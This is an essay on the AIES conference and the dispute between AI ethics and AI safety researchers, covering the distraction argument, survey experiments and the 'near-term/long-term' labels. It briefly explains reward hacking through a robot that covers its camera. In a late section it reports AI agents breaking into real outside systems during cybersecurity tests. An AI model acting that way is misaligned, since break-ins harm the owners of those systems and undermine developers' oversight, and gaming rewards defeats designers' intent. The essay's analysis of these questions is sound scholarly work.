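# The AIES conference and the divide between AI ethics and AI safety

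## What is AIES, and what divides the two groups of researchers?

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is a yearly academic meeting about the effects of artificial intelligence on people and societies. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) founded it jointly with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and it first met in 2018. Its organisers have invited work on both AI ethics and AI safety from the start. AI ethics researchers mainly study harms from systems already in use, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and a lack of accountability. AI safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, and much of their work concerns catastrophes that more advanced systems could cause. The two fields overlap, but relations between their researchers are often poor.

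### The conference

The first call for papers, ACM SIGAI's *New Conference*, went out in 2017. Its topics included fairness, transparency, law and the future of work, as well as "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI", which are closer to the concerns of safety researchers. The organisers argued that only people from many disciplines working together could deal with such questions, and they wrote the submission rules to accommodate different disciplines. Computer scientists publish in conference proceedings, but journals in some other fields reject work that has already appeared there. Authors could therefore publish a one-page abstract in the proceedings and keep the full paper for a journal.

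The first conference opened in New Orleans in February 2018, just before AAAI's main conference. More than 300 people registered, filling it to capacity, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018). Each of the four program chairs was responsible for a field: Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova for AI, Jason Furman of Harvard for AI and jobs, Gary Marchant of Arizona State University for law, and Huw Price of Cambridge for philosophy.

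AIES's *Program Guide for the Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference* (2025) gives figures for the conference's first eight years. The percentages below are calculated from those figures.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 | 38% |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 | 32% |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 | 34% |
| 2021 | 278 | 106 | 38% |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 | 34% |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 29% |
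| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32% |
| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 32% |

Submissions stayed between 211 and 278 from 2019 to 2023, almost doubled in 2024, and rose by another 60 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure excludes a handful of papers that the chairs rejected without review. In the guide's welcome, the program chairs mention 57 papers for 2018, four fewer than in their table. The conference chairs call the 2025 selection the most competitive so far, but by these numbers 2023 was more competitive.

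The ninth AIES conference took place in Malmö, Sweden, on 12–14 October 2026. AAAI (2026), which publishes the proceedings, still describes the conference's chairs as coming from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy. *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026) lists four keynote talks, a panel, six paper sessions, four discussion sessions and posters.

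### The two groups

Häggström (2024) writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the two fields differ mostly in emphasis. Häggström is a mathematician who admits to being closer to the safety side.

Two papers from the 2025 AIES guide are fairly typical of AI ethics research. Mattea Sim and colleagues studied how gender-biased pictures from image generators affect viewers' implicit biases. Rawisara Lohanimit and colleagues examined privacy in image datasets, using pregnancy ultrasounds as a case study.

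*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety's technical agenda to an earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of the problems in that paper is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its camera. Another problem is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise a system whose work is too plentiful or too difficult to check piece by piece.

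The groups also tend to explain failure differently. Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers often attribute it to a badly specified objective, and ethics researchers to social arrangements that a system encodes and spreads. If a program that ranks job applicants places women too low, a safety researcher might ask what the developers told it to maximise and why that differed from what they wanted. An ethics researcher would more likely ask about the hiring records it learned from, who chose the goal, and whether the company should be using such a program. Both could call their task "alignment" and mean different things by it.

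Both groups publish at the large general conferences on machine learning, including NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI's own. For specialist venues, Roytburg and Miller chose AIES, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning (SaTML). FAccT takes its name from the vocabulary of AI ethics, while SaTML's subject is closer to safety. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, so their count excludes work that never reached a conference. In that count, most co-authorship is between researchers in the same group.

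The split is older than AIES. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) described two factions among AI experts. "Futurists" think attention should go to the radical changes that long-term AI might bring, while "presentists" think it should go to AI that exists now or soon will. Baum traced the futurists back to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who in 1965 foresaw machines improving themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. He traced the presentists to the shift towards narrow, practical systems that most researchers made after early predictions of human-level machines failed. The success of deep learning and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then sharpened the dispute, and the book brought the futurists a burst of serious attention.

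Baum's factions do not coincide with AI ethics and AI safety. Many presentists had no particular interest in social harm and worked on near-term systems because they thought speculation was bad science. Some futurists simply wanted to build a machine with human-level intelligence. Others were motivated by the ethical view that all lives count equally, including future lives, which may be far more numerous. Baum found it ironic that a belief in equality leads some people to fight racial bias in software that assesses criminals but can lead a futurist to treat that bias as a small matter. Baum proposed instead to divide researchers into those who care about AI's effects on society and those who pursue AI for its intellectual interest. Baum uses "near-term" and "long-term" to refer to when the AI itself exists, but the labels have other senses, which Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) discussed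 at AIES in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*.

### The distraction argument

Safety researchers have a complaint of their own about AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller call it the scoping argument: a demand for justice or inclusion may be right and still not tell an engineer what to change in a model. Häggström, however, expected to find equal hostility on both sides and did not. Calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, usually on the ground that talk of future catastrophe is a distraction. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

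1. The attention and money available for AI's problems are limited.
2. Concern about future catastrophe takes a share of both.
3. Work on present harms therefore gets less than it otherwise would.
4. The catastrophes are too unlikely, or too remote, to justify that loss.

The argument depends on the claim that catastrophe is unlikely, which critics often leave unstated. If catastrophe were likely, it would make sense to move money towards preventing it.

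Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, argued in the New York Times in 2016 that worry about superhuman machines was a distraction from discrimination that developers were already building into software (*Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*). The law professor Ryan Calo developed the argument more fully a year later in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017). Calo wrote that the strongest reason not to dwell on runaway machines was that policymakers might neglect immediate harms and investment in research on AI's present social effects might dry up. Calo also thought a disaster caused by runaway machines unlikely, and found it hard to believe that a machine could be so primitive that it pursues one arbitrary goal and yet so advanced that it outwits all of humanity. But Calo granted that even a remote chance of such a disaster perhaps deserved some attention.

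Calo returned to the subject in Undark in 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. Calo wrote that society could in theory attend to both kinds of risk, but that in practice "money and attention are finite". Calo also suggested two possible reasons companies might emphasize extinction. Discussing a hypothetical threat costs them less than fixing bias or lost jobs, and a technology that could end the world sounds like a powerful product. Still, Calo thought most of the signatories were sincere.

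Häggström replies that total funding may not be fixed, since alarm about catastrophe could bring new money to the study of AI's effects as a whole. AI ethics gains if every extra dollar for AI safety comes with more than one extra dollar for the whole field, and loses if it comes with less. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and the early evidence Häggström cites is encouraging but thin. Measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose during 2023, after two open letters had put existential risk in the news, but the letters may have contributed little to the rise because ChatGPT had appeared only the previous November. In an experiment that Friedrich ran in 2023, people who were first exposed to AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics problems.

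*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer reply. The co-authors include Prunkl and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause in AI development. They reconstruct the argument from press articles and blog posts. In their version, talk about existential risk supposedly has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to draft laws for systems that do not exist yet. They ask whether each effect is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

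Swoboda and colleagues find the causal link missing nearly everywhere. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom and may explain much of the worry too. On legislation, they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. That example is weaker than it looks, because legislators had already worked on the vetoed bill, and their time is one of the things Calo was counting. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, a developer worried about bias might put effort into cleaning the training data, which on some views of existential risk would do nothing to reduce that risk.

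### An experiment on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument directly. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants in each treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts about one topic: AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

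The existential headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument held for public concern, ratings of immediate harms should have dropped. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on those ratings, with P values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted because they tested many hypotheses.

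| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven effects points towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The effect did not recur in the third study, which was larger but not an exact repeat. Its participants rated every kind of outcome, while those in the second study rated one statement for each measure. Across all groups in the third study, people thought immediate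 harms were more likely than existential ones.

This is decent evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public stop caring about bias or misinformation. But it covers a single sitting with five headlines, and months of news coverage might have a different effect. A rating scale also lets people score everything high, which a limited budget would not allow. The first two studies did include rankings, which force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their test of the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release than the paper's title is, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

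The experiment does not test Calo's worry about research money. A funder can care about algorithmic bias as much as ever and still give the next grant to someone working on reward hacking. Swoboda and colleagues mention that AI ethics organisations have continued to receive funding, but this does not show how much they would have received without the competition. Testing this would require grant records from before and after 2023 and a way to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT.

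Even a clear answer about money would not settle whether it was well spent, since that depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Calo's case on this point has weakened since 2017, when he could cite mainstream researchers who thought machines capable of intending harm were hundreds of years away. By 2024, Häggström reports, estimates of the time left before AI rivals humanity for control were often less than ten years.

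## What part did Huw Price and Cambridge researchers play?

Huw Price, who chaired the philosophy side of the first AIES conference, was by then running two research centres at Cambridge, one of which studies how humanity might end. His earlier work was on the philosophy of time and the foundations of quantum theory. He left the University of Sydney in 2011 to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), he co-founded it in 2012 with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

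Price was academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) from its opening in 2016 until October 2021. The University of Bonn's career summary, *Prof. Dr. Huw Price*, lists him as academic director of CSER from 2012 to 2018. He therefore held both posts in 2017, while he and the other chairs were preparing the first AIES.

### Two centres with different remits

CSER studies AI as one of several risks "that could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse", in the words of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which now houses it. CFI studies only AI, but it covers the benefits as well as the dangers, and Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy describes CFI's interest as "short-term as well as long-term". Someone who works on biased hiring software would therefore fit in much more easily at CFI than at CSER.

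The centres are still closely related. In a news release on the Future of Life Institute's website, CFI's founders said they had developed the proposal at CSER, which has a narrower remit, but that the new centre would stand alone. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, was to lead CFI's partner group at Oxford, Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell the one at Berkeley. CFI and CSER also run a joint programme on AI's long-term effects, AI: Futures and Responsibility.

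When CFI opened, Price set out his view in *We need the best of human intelligence to make the best of artificial intelligence* (2016). He borrowed an image from Tallinn in which humanity sets off into space in a fleet of giant ships. The ships must be safe and controllable, and the passengers need housing and food, but somebody also has to work out where the fleet is going. Price thought that most attention was going to safety and to fairly short-term effects, such as those on jobs, and that people still knew very little about the destination. He therefore grouped safety with jobs, and separated both from the long-term question of which futures are worth steering towards. That question would remain even if every machine did exactly what its makers intended.

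### Offices at the conference

When ACM SIGAI announced the conference in 2017, it named Price as co-chair for philosophy, before the organisers had named anyone for law. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists him as chair of both philosophy paper sessions and the two invited talks that followed, which together filled the last afternoon. Most of the papers in his sessions were about topics such as driverless cars, trust in medical AI and the moral status of machines. He also edited the proceedings with his fellow chairs Furman, Marchant and Rossi, according to dblp's bibliographic record, *AIES 2018* (2018).

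Other people and organisations concerned with existential risk were involved that year. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute were sponsors, along with DeepMind Ethics & Society, IBM Research AI, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Tulane University. The 44-member program committee included Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director; Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER; Stuart Russell; and Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. It also included people better known for AI ethics, such as Shannon Vallor and Virginia Dignum.

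None of this means the Cambridge researchers controlled AIES. A conference's steering committee usually decides its direction from one year to the next, and none of the five members of the AIES committee came from CSER or CFI. They were Vincent Conitzer of Duke, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State, Sven Koenig of the University of Southern California, Bobby Schnabel of the University of Colorado Boulder, and Rossi. Rossi was the only program chair who also sat on the committee.

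Price seems to have chaired the conference for only one year. Conitzer, Hadfield and Vallor (2019) signed the *AIES 2019 program chairs' welcome*, and dblp's *AIES 2019* (2019) lists the same three as editors of the proceedings. The 2020 proceedings, which include Cave's *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), had four new editors, Annette Markham, Julia Powles, Toby Walsh and Anne Washington. None of these seven came from CSER or CFI. Papers are the only contribution to AIES that can be traced to Cambridge after the first year, but these are only the most visible posts, and staff at the two centres may well have continued to review submissions.

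### Two papers by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh

Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, had a paper at the first conference, *An AI Race: Rhetoric and Risks*. It shared the best paper award with a paper on a method for visualising what happens inside a deep reinforcement learning system, according to AIES's *Best Paper Award* (2018). CSER's *Best Paper Award* (2018) mentions only the Cambridge winners. Price was academic director of both their centres when they wrote the paper, and Cave was on the program committee. AIES named no judges when it announced the award, so it is unclear whether Price or Cave had any say in it.

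In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examine the habit of describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage. They accept that the description has some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. But they treat talk of a race and an actual race as separate sources of risk. An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and it may make conflict more likely. Talk of a race could do harm even where there is none, because a government that believes it is behind has a reason to start competing. They also consider what researchers can do about this, including how to describe AI development in ways that would encourage cooperation.

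Such a paper could appeal to both groups because a company in a hurry may skip the checks that would have caught a biased lending model, as well as the checks on a system that could do far more harm. People can object to the hurry without agreeing on which danger is more important.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made the general case a year later in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), which they wrote for the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* at its invitation, as CSER reports. It was not an AIES paper. By short-term issues they mean challenges that have arrived or are about to, and by long-term issues those that are further off and less certain. They think it a mistake to see the two as disconnected, and they give each group a reason to pay attention to the other:

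- People concerned with the long term should look at present issues because the research directions, policies and collaborations that take shape now could have a large effect on later outcomes.
- People concerned with the short term could make use of the other group's forecasting and its work on contingencies.

These reasons are not equally strong. If early rules on AI are hard to undo, a person worried about extinction has to care about those rules to achieve their own aims. A person worried about biased software only gains forecasts to plan with, and might not want them if they think they are guesswork. Neither reason addresses Calo's worry about limited money.

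Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, turned the call into a policy proposal. Matthijs Maas was at CSER by then, and had presented a paper in the same AIES session as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2018. Charlotte Stix had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI. Stix and Maas borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. It suits cases where the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples.

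Stix and Maas defend their proposal on the grounds that policymakers listen to a united field and treat a divided one as a set of interest groups. They give three examples from other technologies. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the treaty of 1972. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarreled publicly in the early 2000s, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to get politicians interested in developing the technology responsibly. Three selected cases can't show that unity made the difference. Stix and Maas also acknowledge that their account of the disagreements in AI is only a sketch, which interviews or surveys would improve. The proposal is most convincing for measures such as testing requirements, which both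 groups might want for different reasons. It is less useful when the groups disagree about priorities, because that disagreement is itself the practical problem they need to resolve.

### Price's argument from risk management

Price joined the public dispute in 2023, after the journal *Nature* ran a June editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. He replied with Matthew Connelly, a historian who was then CSER's director. Their letter, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (Price and Connelly, 2023), came out in October and grew out of a longer July draft, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). In the draft, they call it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also give examples of how present and future risks connect. For instance, algorithms that keep people hooked on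 their phones may be worsening a mental health crisis, and a society in that state will cope less well with any other threat.

Price then developed the draft's main argument alone in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), and *Royal Society Open Science* published a version in 2024 (Price, 2024). The title means that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price gives no formula, but a simple one would be that a failure with probability *p* and damage *D* is ignorable only if *p* × *D* is below some tolerance *t*. The probability must then be below *t*/*D*, which shrinks as the damage grows.

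Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that the rubber seals on the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. With AI, eight billion people could die, so Price takes a stricter standard from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept.

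Price concludes that people who want to set extinction risk aside need a much stronger case than people who want it investigated. Emergency rooms similarly send many healthy people for heart tests because missing one heart attack can do so much harm. He objects that the editors of *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss the pessimists so confidently, though he does not say that the pessimists are right.

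An obvious worry is that such a rule would let a person demand action on almost any invented catastrophe, because scaling NASA's target by the number of lives alone gives an acceptable risk of about one in 100 trillion. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". Price grants that the point is reasonable but thinks it irrelevant here, because the probabilities that experts give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on the experts' estimates much more than on the low bar. It gives people who distrust those estimates, as Calo did, no reason yet to change their minds.

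The rule also leaves open how much attention a serious risk should get. Price does not discuss scarce resources in the July draft, but in the later *Big Bang, Low Bar* he accepts that time and money are finite and that somebody has to choose. He argues that a joined-up field would waste less on narrow specialisms. That may be so, but if funders divided their money strictly by *p* × *D*, nearly all of it could go to extinction risk, which is what supporters of the *Nature* editorial fear. Price plainly does not want that. He calls for a community that includes people from both sides and describes the recent polarisation as itself a "wholly unnecessary distraction". He cites CFI as an institution that set out to cover both kinds of risk. He does not mention AIES, and there is no good evidence that he joined the conference to bring the groups together.

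### A critical history of intelligence

Researchers at the Cambridge centres wrote about advanced AI in different ways. Price's 2016 article quoted Stuart Russell's remark that superhuman AI would be "the biggest event in human history", and welcomed an open letter on safe and beneficial AI, which the Future of Life Institute had organised and thousands of people had signed. Cave's AIES 2020 paper on intelligence disputed the letter's claim that everything civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence. Cave thinks this is false unless "intelligence" covers every human talent, and objects that the word has a bad history.

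That history begins with Aristotle, who held that people with more reason are born to rule and people with less are natural slaves. European colonisers later used this argument. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", tried to show that mental ability was hereditary and that it determined who succeeded in life. American psychologists in the eugenics movement then took a French test meant to find children who needed special education and used it to rank whole populations. One of them, Carl Brigham, used tests of 1.75 million army recruits to rank "Nordic" people highest, and later admitted that the analysis was baseless.

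Cave argues that this legacy helps explain the fear of superintelligence. People in a culture that has long believed the cleverest should rule will expect cleverer machines to rule over them. The fear should then be strongest among those whose position rests on a claim to superior intellect, and Cave connects this with Crawford's observation that the loudest voices on the subject were affluent white men. People already oppressed by self-declared superiors might find the prospect of being ruled by machines less novel. Cave also suspects that the same habit of mind leads people to sympathise more with lawyers who may lose their jobs to AI than with poorer people whom the technology is more likely to hurt.

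This account describes where a fear comes from, but a fear with a disreputable origin can still be justified. The usual technical worry, which Price mentions in a footnote, is about badly specified goals, and it does not depend on the idea that intelligence confers a right to dominate. Cave does not claim to have refuted that worry, and presents the links to AI as lines of enquiry. At least one of them would be fairly easy to test, because researchers could use a survey to find out whether people who believe in a natural hierarchy of intelligence are also more afraid of AI.

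Cave had co-written the appeal for bridging only a year earlier, so the difference in emphasis appeared within Cave's own work as well as across the two centres. In AIES's *Paper Session 8* (2020), Cave's paper came immediately before the one by Prunkl and Whittlestone. Whittlestone was also at CFI at the time.

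## What did Prunkl and Whittlestone argue, and does it hold?

Prunkl and Whittlestone presented their six-page paper in New York in February 2020. Prunkl worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had a reputation for long-term work. They accept that researchers on AI and society have different priorities and that some of the disagreements are fundamental. But they think that "near-term" and "long-term" describe those disagreements badly, and that relying on the labels causes confusion and makes the conflict worse.

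### What the labels mix together

Their evidence is a table of definitions from earlier writing. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or mostly, once AI is much more advanced. A harm that today's systems will cause in thirty years fits neither definition.

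Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also raised the question of how well people understand an issue when they described the immediate challenges as having "fairly clear players and parameters". Edward Parson and colleagues put existential risk at the long-term end, which adds the question of how bad the harm could be.

Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that each label refers to a cluster of issues. "Near-term" issues tend to arise soon, from current or foreseeable systems, and to have mostly immediate consequences, large or small. "Long-term" issues tend to arise far in the future, from great advances in AI, and to threaten severe and lasting harm.

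Sorting people into these clusters hides differences within each one. Those who worry about advanced AI disagree about why it is dangerous and what to do about it now. Someone who works on current systems may feel a special duty to people alive today, think advanced AI is too distant to study, or consider today's problems as serious as any future ones. Issues that fall between "immediate" and "very long-term" may also get no attention.

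The labels can also lead people to misread each other. The paper's example is an exchange from 2016, when the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of AAAI when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. He took this to refute Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

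Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Etzioni had not asked his survey respondents about a threat. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. Bostrom had also written that his argument did not require a breakthrough to be close. Russell, who was prominent among those worried about AI, had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and Etzioni had counted him as not worried. Etzioni apologised for quoting a researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he stood by his data.

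Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk already. That seems right, but the Etzioni example is weaker evidence that the labels are at fault. He inferred "not a threat" from "not soon", and he could have made that mistake even if nobody had divided the field into near-term and long-term.

### The four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the two labels with four questions about a piece of research:

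- Capabilities: does it concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern AI's immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future?
- Certainty: does it concern issues that people understand fairly well or more speculative ones?
- Extremity: does it concern impacts of every size or mainly the very large ones?

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are each a spectrum. The first two are things people might mean by "near" and "long", while the last two are closer to reasons for choosing what to study.

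The paper's one chart plots capabilities on the horizontal axis, from current systems on the left to very advanced ones on the right, and impacts on the vertical axis, from immediate at the bottom to distant at the top. Prunkl and Whittlestone put AI Now, a research institute at New York University, in the bottom left corner. The Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford mostly works along the top, on the distant effects of both current and advanced systems. CFI covers a much wider area. Prunkl and Whittlestone place themselves in the upper left, where researchers study the medium- and long-term effects of systems that exist or soon will. They say they work there mainly because others have neglected it.

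The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) called the paper "much needed" and praised it for giving researchers concrete language for discussing one another's work. The summary's writer also noticed that the gaps the paper identifies are the ones Prunkl and Whittlestone work on.

The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* makes a fuller case for the middle of the chart. People who study current applications tend to react to scandals, such as racial bias in software that rates prisoners for parole. People who study human-level AI have to make such broad assumptions that their work offers little guidance for decisions today. The essay connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that nobody can predict a technology's effects early on, and by the time the effects are obvious it is often too late to change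 them. It proposes a "sweet spot" 5 to 15 years ahead.

### The beliefs underneath

Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that much of the divide comes from a tension between prioritizing problems that are more certain and prioritizing those whose effects would be more extreme. The funder Open Philanthropy said that, all else equal, it preferred to work on developments that would affect more people more deeply. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which nobody can work on productively because nobody has been there.

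Some of the other disagreements are moral ones, about whether people owe more to those alive now than to future generations and whether the worst off should come first. Prunkl and Whittlestone expect someone who puts the worst off first to work on fairness or social justice, whatever they think about certainty and extremity. Most such people probably do, but it does not follow from the principle. Someone could put the worst off first and still work on preventing extinction because they think dying is worse than being treated unfairly.

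The remaining disagreements are factual: how fast AI will improve, how badly a loss of privacy would damage society, how likely an existential catastrophe is, and whether anyone can do much about the distant future. Someone who expects sudden progress within a few years has a reason to start on the problems of advanced AI now, while someone who expects slow progress can deal with today's problems first.

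The paper ends with three recommendations. Researchers should say what they mean by "near-term" or "long-term", especially whether they mean capabilities or impacts. They should also state the beliefs behind their priorities. Prunkl and Whittlestone praise Allan Dafoe for stating that his research agenda focused on extreme risks, but think he could have explained why. Finally, researchers should try to understand the assumptions of people with other priorities. Conferences, workshops and journals could help by hosting debates about these disagreements.

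### Two test cases

One of the paper's examples is lasting inequality caused by decision systems already in use. A good recent comparison is the set of incidents, revealed in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The evaluator METR reported on them that August, and Anthropic described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

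| Dimension | Lasting inequality from decision systems | Break-ins by agents during tests |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current | Current |
| Impacts | Begin now and might last for generations | Immediate |
| Certainty | Good evidence of bias, much less on how long its effects last | Good evidence of the break-ins, much less on what stronger agents would do |
| Extremity | Potentially very large, but well short of extinction | Limited so far, possibly extreme with stronger agents |

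The inequality case is "near-term" by capability and "long-term" by impact, so it shows why the two need separating. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise it as a question and do not describe how the harm would become permanent. A hiring program might, for example, reject people from a poor district, who then gain less experience and save less money. The next program would learn from these people's thinner records, and their children would start with less. But "long-term" is still vague here. A sociologist might count fifty years as long-term, while someone comparing the harm with extinction would ask why a later government could not undo it. The two could put the issue at the same height on the chart and disagree completely about its importance.

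The second case involves a worry that people used to call "long-term", that AI agents might act outside the limits their developers set. The worry now arises from current systems and has immediate effects. The incidents let researchers study part of the problem with evidence, which weakens Ng's comparison with Mars, though they do not show how likely a catastrophe is.

### How the labels expire

Häggström wants to abandon "long-term" for this reason. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast he knew of, by Ajeya Cotra, had a median date for transformative AI three decades away. By 2024 many leading experts thought transformative AI might come within the decade, so calling it "long-term" had become confusing.

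Forecasts have become shorter still. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial and deliberate slowdown. Others expect a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. Even "mid-term" does not cover all of this range. Counted from 2026, the Cambridge essay's window runs from 2031 to 2041, which includes Erdil's date but starts four years after the AI Futures Project's.

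The capabilities dimension holds up better because it refers to what a system can do. But "much more advanced than today" describes a different system each year, so issues will move left on the chart as AI improves. Researchers can avoid this by following the paper's first recommendation and naming the ability they have in mind, such as the ability to replace the best human AI researchers.

Short AI timelines also make one of the moral disagreements less important. Häggström still accepts the argument that future generations make extinction especially bad, but he has become less keen to use it in public. If AI might kill everyone within years, people can see why that matters without thinking about those who would live thousands of years from now. Appealing to future generations may even make the danger sound less urgent than he thinks it is.

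### Are there two clusters after all?

Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that their dimensions are not entirely independent, because anyone who studies the largest possible harms may have to accept more speculation. The most obvious objection to their paper is that if most researchers who study advanced systems also study distant, uncertain and extreme effects, the old labels are a reasonable shorthand and four dimensions add little. The paper has no data on how often these interests coincide. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote a handful of definitions in a table, and they placed the research groups on the chart by judgement.

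The best reply is that people's interests may be more tightly clustered than the problems are. Most writing on existential catastrophe from AI treats it as one decisive event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another route, in which smaller harms of the kind usually called ethical or social build up until they pass a critical threshold. The outcome is speculative, extreme and possibly distant, but the process could start with current systems. A researcher who used only the two clusters could easily miss this route. The example supports the reply even if the route is unlikely, though it would have to be fairly likely to change anyone's priorities.

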